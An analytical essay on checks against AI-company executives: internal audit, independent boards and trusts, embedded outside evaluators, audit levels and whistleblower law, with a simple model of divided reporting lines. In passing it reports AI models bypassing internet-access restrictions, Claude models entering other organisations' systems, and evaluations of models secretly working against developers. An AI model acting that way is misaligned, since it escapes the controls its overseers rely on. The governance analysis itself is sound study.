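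Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, has since taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. In August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to this work, according to one of The Indian Express's unnamed sources. Few heads of security could reassign that many people. But he is now responsible for both shipping products and protecting systems, and he will have to choose when the two conflict. The EU's Code of Practice separates similar duties in its rule on monitoring severe risks, although that rule doesn't cover every security project.

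OpenAI also dissolved a team that checked other people's work. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a Financial Times report on the preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. Senior staff in separate teams took over its subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before it goes public, and Altman had asked employees to focus on the core ChatGPT business. The company's head of safety and its ethics lead had also left recently.

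The reorganisation doesn't prove that management wanted a weaker check. Specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems earlier, but they may also find it harder to delay a launch if they answer to the person responsible for it. Whether OpenAI weakened the check depends on who now appoints these specialists and whether they can still block a release. The published report doesn't settle either question.

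### A stop that management accepted

OpenAI's decision in late September to hold back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the clearest example of management accepting an internal objection. IT之家 reports that the company attributed the delay to safety concerns raised by its own researchers. If so, those researchers persuaded executives to postpone a launch.

This doesn't show that the researchers could have stopped the launch by themselves. They objected soon after OpenAI had admitted that its models were still bypassing new restrictions on internet access, and had paused training of its strongest ones, so executives had their own reasons to avoid another incident. A better test of the researchers' power would be a case where management disagreed with their objection but still acted on it.

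Employees have also made executives back down by threatening to leave. According to another New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's leaders discussed making countries compete against one another to fund the company. They dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it, though former colleagues remember otherwise. Such threats can work even when employees have no formal power, but only while the company needs those employees.

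None of these accounts shows a team using a formal power to block another team and management upholding the block. Murati's case comes closest, but there a senior executive, rather than a team, forced a model to go through a review it might otherwise have skipped.

Such cases may still be common, because a successful check rarely makes news. Suppose a company's teams stop 100 improper requests a year and miss one. If the press reports 1 in 1,000 successes and half of all failures, it will report on average 0.1 successes and 0.5 failures a year. Five out of six published cases would be failures, even though the teams stopped 99 percent of the requests.

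The published cases therefore can't show how often cross-checks work, and two companies would be too small a sample anyway. They are better evidence of how a check can fail, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a lawyer who works for the security chief may not restrain him. To estimate how often checks succeed, an independent reviewer would need a company's full record of requests its teams refused, including those an executive later allowed.

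## Making teams answer to different superiors

A chief executive can make four teams conform because they all ultimately report to him. A company can change that by having some of them report elsewhere, such as to the board of directors, an outside organisation or the state. How much this helps depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checkers, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can stop anything.

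### An auditor who reports to the board

Internal audit is a department that examines whether a company's other controls work and reports to the board. Banks and listed companies routinely have one. In the design that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI companies, a chief audit executive suggests which controls to examine over the next year, and the board approves the plan. The auditors are separate from the product and safety teams and have no bonus that depends on a launch. Only the board should be able to dismiss the chief audit executive, because a chief executive who could fire her would still be her superior in practice.

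The people who best understand a company's controls often helped to build them. An engineer who moved to internal audit soon after designing the access system would be judging her own work. Gomez and colleagues suggest a rule from banking supervision, a cooling-off period during which she could not audit her old team.

They also compare three ways to staff the department. Employees know the systems and work inside the company's security, but outsiders may accuse the company of judging itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it needs access to the company's secrets and may hope to sell the company other services. They think a mixed team strikes the best balance, with an internal chief audit executive running the programme and bringing in specialists for particular audits. A company can change its approach over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it began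 with outside auditors, moved to a mixed team and had a largely internal one by 2024.

In the mixed version, the outsiders can also lack access to the most sensitive evidence, so they depend on the insiders' honesty. When the AI evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from the company's answers to a list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

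Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues would let them see organisation charts and board minutes freely, but control access to logs and model weights through monitored sessions or isolated rooms. If auditors see only the written procedures, they can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether anyone follows it. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix a known flaw, which hackers then used. An auditor who can't see the technical evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain why.

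Software could read the logs continuously, so auditors wouldn't have to wait for the next yearly review. But Gomez and colleagues note that somebody then has to oversee the software, and they quote earlier researchers who called this a potential "infinite regress". An infrastructure administrator who maintains the audit software could make it ignore her own account.

Internal audit adds a fifth team, with a different superior, to the circle of four. But it can't lock the weights or suspend an administrator, so its findings matter only if the board acts on them.

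### A board with legal powers

A law could give a board more power. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Congress would create a board of technical experts, and the project would need its approval before training a larger model or using a new one internally. Each time, the technical staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and approval would require a supermajority of the board.

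Hastings-Woodhouse would model appointments to her board on those to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can enter the plants and demand a reply to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy doesn't have to follow them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board's decisions to be binding.

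She would put two other bodies below the board. A special inspector general would audit the project, with the same legal powers as federal inspectors general to obtain records and hear from whistleblowers. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe without deciding what to do about it, because people who want a project to continue may underestimate its dangers. Any worried employee could also halt the work, as workers on Toyota's production lines can, but a pause longer than an hour would need a senior person's agreement.

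The president would run this project and nominate its board. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, he could probably dismiss the board's members too. The proposed board's binding authority makes it stronger but may also make its members easier to fire, because forbidding a training run would probably count as exercising executive power.

### Who chooses the board

Private companies have found other ways to keep a chief executive from choosing his own overseers. OpenAI's four-person Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the Foundation appoints and can replace the company's directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.

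This arrangement is strong on paper because the committee has the power to block and its members don't owe their seats to Altman. But when the structure took effect, most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The committee is therefore more independent of the chief executive than the board it belongs to.

OpenAI's history shows that a board may also be unable to use its power to dismiss a chief executive if too few employees are willing to go on working without him. When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

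Anthropic gives part of this role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's 2023 announcement described five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who would elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. More recently, they gained the right to approve outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, which gives them a source of information that management doesn't select.

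The chief executive would find it hard to fill such a trust with allies, because he doesn't appoint the trustees and can't offer them a larger bonus after a launch. But the trustees need oversight too. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trustees behave badly, but a large enough group of investors who want faster growth could also use it to weaken the body that is supposed to resist them.

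An independent committee may add little when one person controls the board, as at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, holds most of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can decide who sits on the board. Even if Meta set up the independent committee that the White House Accord asks for and staffed it with conscientious people, they would know that Zuckerberg could decline to re-elect them. They would ultimately answer to him even when making decisions about his own conduct.

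### Outsiders inside the company

Staff at an outside organisation don't depend on the company's board for their jobs. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally and much depends on the controls around the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

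In September 2026 Anthropic promised access of this kind, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators will watch models in training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its systems. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work.

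Accenture would fail an ordinary test of independence. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, so a critical report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company while doing significant other business with it. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry hasn't settled how to fund evaluators, and is discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

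Under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. It is more financially independent than Accenture, but both need Anthropic's permission to return.

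OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and journalists and the assessors have described the programme's limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It may speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised |
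| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitoring works | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

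Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving both the members of the assessment teams and the staff they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, accused it of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

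Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed terms, under which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

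Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that an executive ordered her to switch off the monitoring of one model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that would bar Apollo from publishing what she said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers would then know that something was missing, but probably not what. If the engineer wasn't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter with her in any depth, so management might learn of her complaint before anyone had investigated it.

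Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme and likes the choice of assessors, but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, which is more freedom than most outside testers have had. Mowshowitz is less impressed by Goodfire's part, which looks to him like contract work for OpenAI.

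Better access alone would not make these assessors a check on a chief executive, because their four assignments deal with how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice. An assessor might come across an executive's private copy of a model, but none is assigned to look for one. To guard against such copies, a company would have to let an outsider inspect access records and the register of copies, and talk to the administrators without asking management first.

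### What an audit takes for granted

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what outsiders would need to do to rule out deception. They propose four levels of audit, each with deeper access and fewer assumptions about the company's honesty than the last. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What could still escape the auditors |
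|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion among several parties; sabotage of the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues say that some recent assessments reach the first level, and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. But an auditor at the second level assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Such an audit can catch carelessness or a rule that nobody follows, but it isn't designed to catch a chief executive who has persuaded four teams to tell the same story.

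Even the third level might miss a conspiracy among several parties. It also depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent, much as Hurwicz's circle of guards depends on someone who would do the job regardless. The fourth level is meant to remove the need for that trust through surprise inspections, rewards for employees who reveal secret computing, and several independently selected audit teams that depend on nothing in common. Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

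Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit alone independent enough. They also worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. In other industries, regulators treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees as a threat to its independence. Few companies build the most advanced AI, so specialist auditors may find it hard to keep each client below that share. At the third level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

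Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses an auditor's request for information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would be a stronger deterrent to hiding an access log than Apollo's right to mention a refusal.

Someone must still judge the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee accounting firms after Enron collapsed. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They recognise that a government could capture it, so they want it to have several sources of funding and to be acceptable in more than one country.

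### Employees who report outside their line

An employee on one of the teams may see things that assessors aren't allowed to look for. She can act as a check on her superiors if she can report them to someone else without losing her job. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, protects some of these reports.

The law forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of this law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A catastrophic risk is defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it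 would have dismissed her anyway.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must pass these reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter, but can leave out an officer or director accused in a report. A complaint about the chief executive can therefore reach the board without passing through him.

SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. That includes most safety researchers, but perhaps not an infrastructure administrator who notices a third copy of the weights or a lawyer who finds an altered log. A secret copy also isn't obviously a catastrophic danger by the law's definition, so an employee who finds one may do better to report a breach of the law itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how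 they protect unreleased weights from insiders. The law doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside researcher instead.

Hastings-Woodhouse criticises similar wording in federal law because experts disagree so much about AI's dangers that an employee may struggle to show that one is "substantial and specific". She would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, with a representative who argues the employee's case so that the employee can stay anonymous.

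A protected employee has less power to act than any other watcher discussed here, since she can only tell someone and rely on that person to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown some willingness to take on a large AI company. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports his claim that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. Bonta doesn't work for OpenAI or own its shares, and he answers to Californian voters, who are the closest thing here to the voters in Hurwicz's example.

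### Why several superiors may be enough

Each of these arrangements shifts the problem of who oversees the overseers to someone else. Internal audit depends on the board, which depends on whoever elects it. The outside assessor depends on whoever pays it and gives it access, and the employee depends on the officials who enforce the law.

Defenders of divided reporting lines can accept all this and reply that a superior can be useful without having the final say, as long as he wants something different from the chief executive. In the earlier calculation, about 1 percent of breaches got through no matter how many teams reported to the chief executive.

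Suppose one of the four teams now answers to a board committee, which he can win over only one time in five. When he can't, that team still has its ordinary 10 percent chance of tolerating the breach. It therefore gives in 28 percent of the time when the other three have given in, and the share of breaches that get through falls from 1.01 percent to 0.29 percent. Moving a second team to another superior, with the same odds and no link to the committee, would lower that share to about 0.09 percent.

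The result depends on the superiors having separate interests. If a founder controls the committee, the figure returns to 1.01 percent. It would also rise if the committee's members and the outside auditor all stood to profit from the same launch. A company should look for superiors who would lose different things if the breach became public. A trustee with no shares, an auditor with other clients and a state official seeking re-election are harder to win over with one offer than three shareholders.

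### What separate superiors cost

Outside auditors increase the number of people who could leak the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, and dividing it among them so that no auditor sees everything. This reduces the danger of a leak but makes it harder for any one auditor to notice that two records don't match.

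Checks by outsiders also take time. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases come about 110 days apart and that even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks, or roughly 40 to 50 percent of that gap. If every release had to wait for an audit, executives would have a strong commercial argument for narrowing the audits. A company could avoid much of the delay by auditing access to the weights on a schedule separate from releases and delaying a release only when the auditors have found a serious fault.

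Divided reporting lines can leave nobody clearly responsible. Suppose the chief executive tells the head of security to restore an administrator's access, and the board committee tells her to keep it frozen. She needs to know in advance whose order counts, or the more forceful superior will prevail. The safest rule for the weights lets either superior close access but requires both to agree to open it. Superiors can also blame one another after a theft, as heads of department can. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor answer for the whole audit, and note that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved financial audits.
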